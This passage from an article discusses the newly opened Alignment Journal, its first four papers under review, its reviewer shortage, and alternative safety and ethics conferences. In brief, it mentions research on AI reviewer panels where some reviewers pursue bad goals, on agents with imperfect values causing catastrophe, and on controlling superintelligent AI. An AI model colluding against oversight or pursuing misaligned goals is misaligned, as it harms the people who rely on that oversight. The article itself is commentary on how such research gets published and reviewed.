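MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could submit to the journal. At the time, it listed four papers under review and none published. It does not appear to have announced any publications or review times since, so nobody can yet tell whether paying reviewers makes the journal fast. The founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

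The four papers fit the intended gap well:

- One asks when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI system's actions, even if some of the reviewers have bad goals.
- One models how an agent that pursues an imperfect version of human values could cause a catastrophe.
- One proves that sufficiently capable agents must contain a model of their surroundings, even if they act partly at random and cannot observe everything.
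- One reviews proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI and concentrates on their limitations.

Literature reviews would be hard to post online first because arXiv's new rule for position papers also covers them. The Alignment Journal normally requires a preprint but makes exceptions for such papers.

Together the four papers needed nine reviewers and had three, and two of the papers had none. The journal opened to everyone that day, so the shortage may have been brief, but it suggests that money alone does not immediately produce people who can check this kind of work.

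### Conferences for safety, ethics and security

Several smaller conferences also take safety research. They have deadlines too, so they don't give researchers more time, but they do offer different reviewers. SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, favours work on security, privacy and reliability, and accepts papers that organise existing knowledge as well as papers with new results. FAccT favours research on how computing systems affect people, including legal and social studies that a machine learning reviewer might not know how to judge. AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, brings together computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) conference, first held in 2025, covers both technical safety and policy.

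A student with a new attack on a chatbot could get expert reviews at SaTML, but the Alignment Journal would probably decline the paper. An impossibility theorem about oversight might get expert reviews at the journal and be declined by SaTML.

### Specialist reviewers and a smaller audience

Authors cannot publish the same work in both the Alignment Journal and a conference. A doctoral student with a good theorem therefore has to choose between a new journal, with reviewers who understand the problem, and a conference that hiring committees recognise. Many students will reasonably choose the conference. The journal may at first suit professors with permanent jobs and researchers at nonprofits, who depend less on publishing in famous venues.

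The Alignment Journal will consider an extended version of a conference paper if it adds substantial results or analysis, but restoring proofs that did not fit into nine pages is not enough. A student could publish a short version at NeurIPS and then spend another year on the full theory, although the short version would still be tied to a conference deadline. If NeurIPS let the Alignment Journal into its Journal Track, authors could get specialist review first and then present their work to the conference's large audience.

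A specialist journal can also become insular. If only twenty people can check a type of proof, they will often review one another's papers, and they may share assumptions that an outsider would question. Krueger had the same worry about safety researchers who published only on forums. The Alignment Journal's founders want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and anyone can volunteer to review a paper on the journal's public list. Volunteers may admire the authors or compete with them, but the founders think this is no worse than letting authors suggest their own reviewers, as many journals do.

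The journal has promised to publish data on its review process. The most useful figures would include how many reviewers came from outside alignment research and how often they found mistakes the specialists missed.
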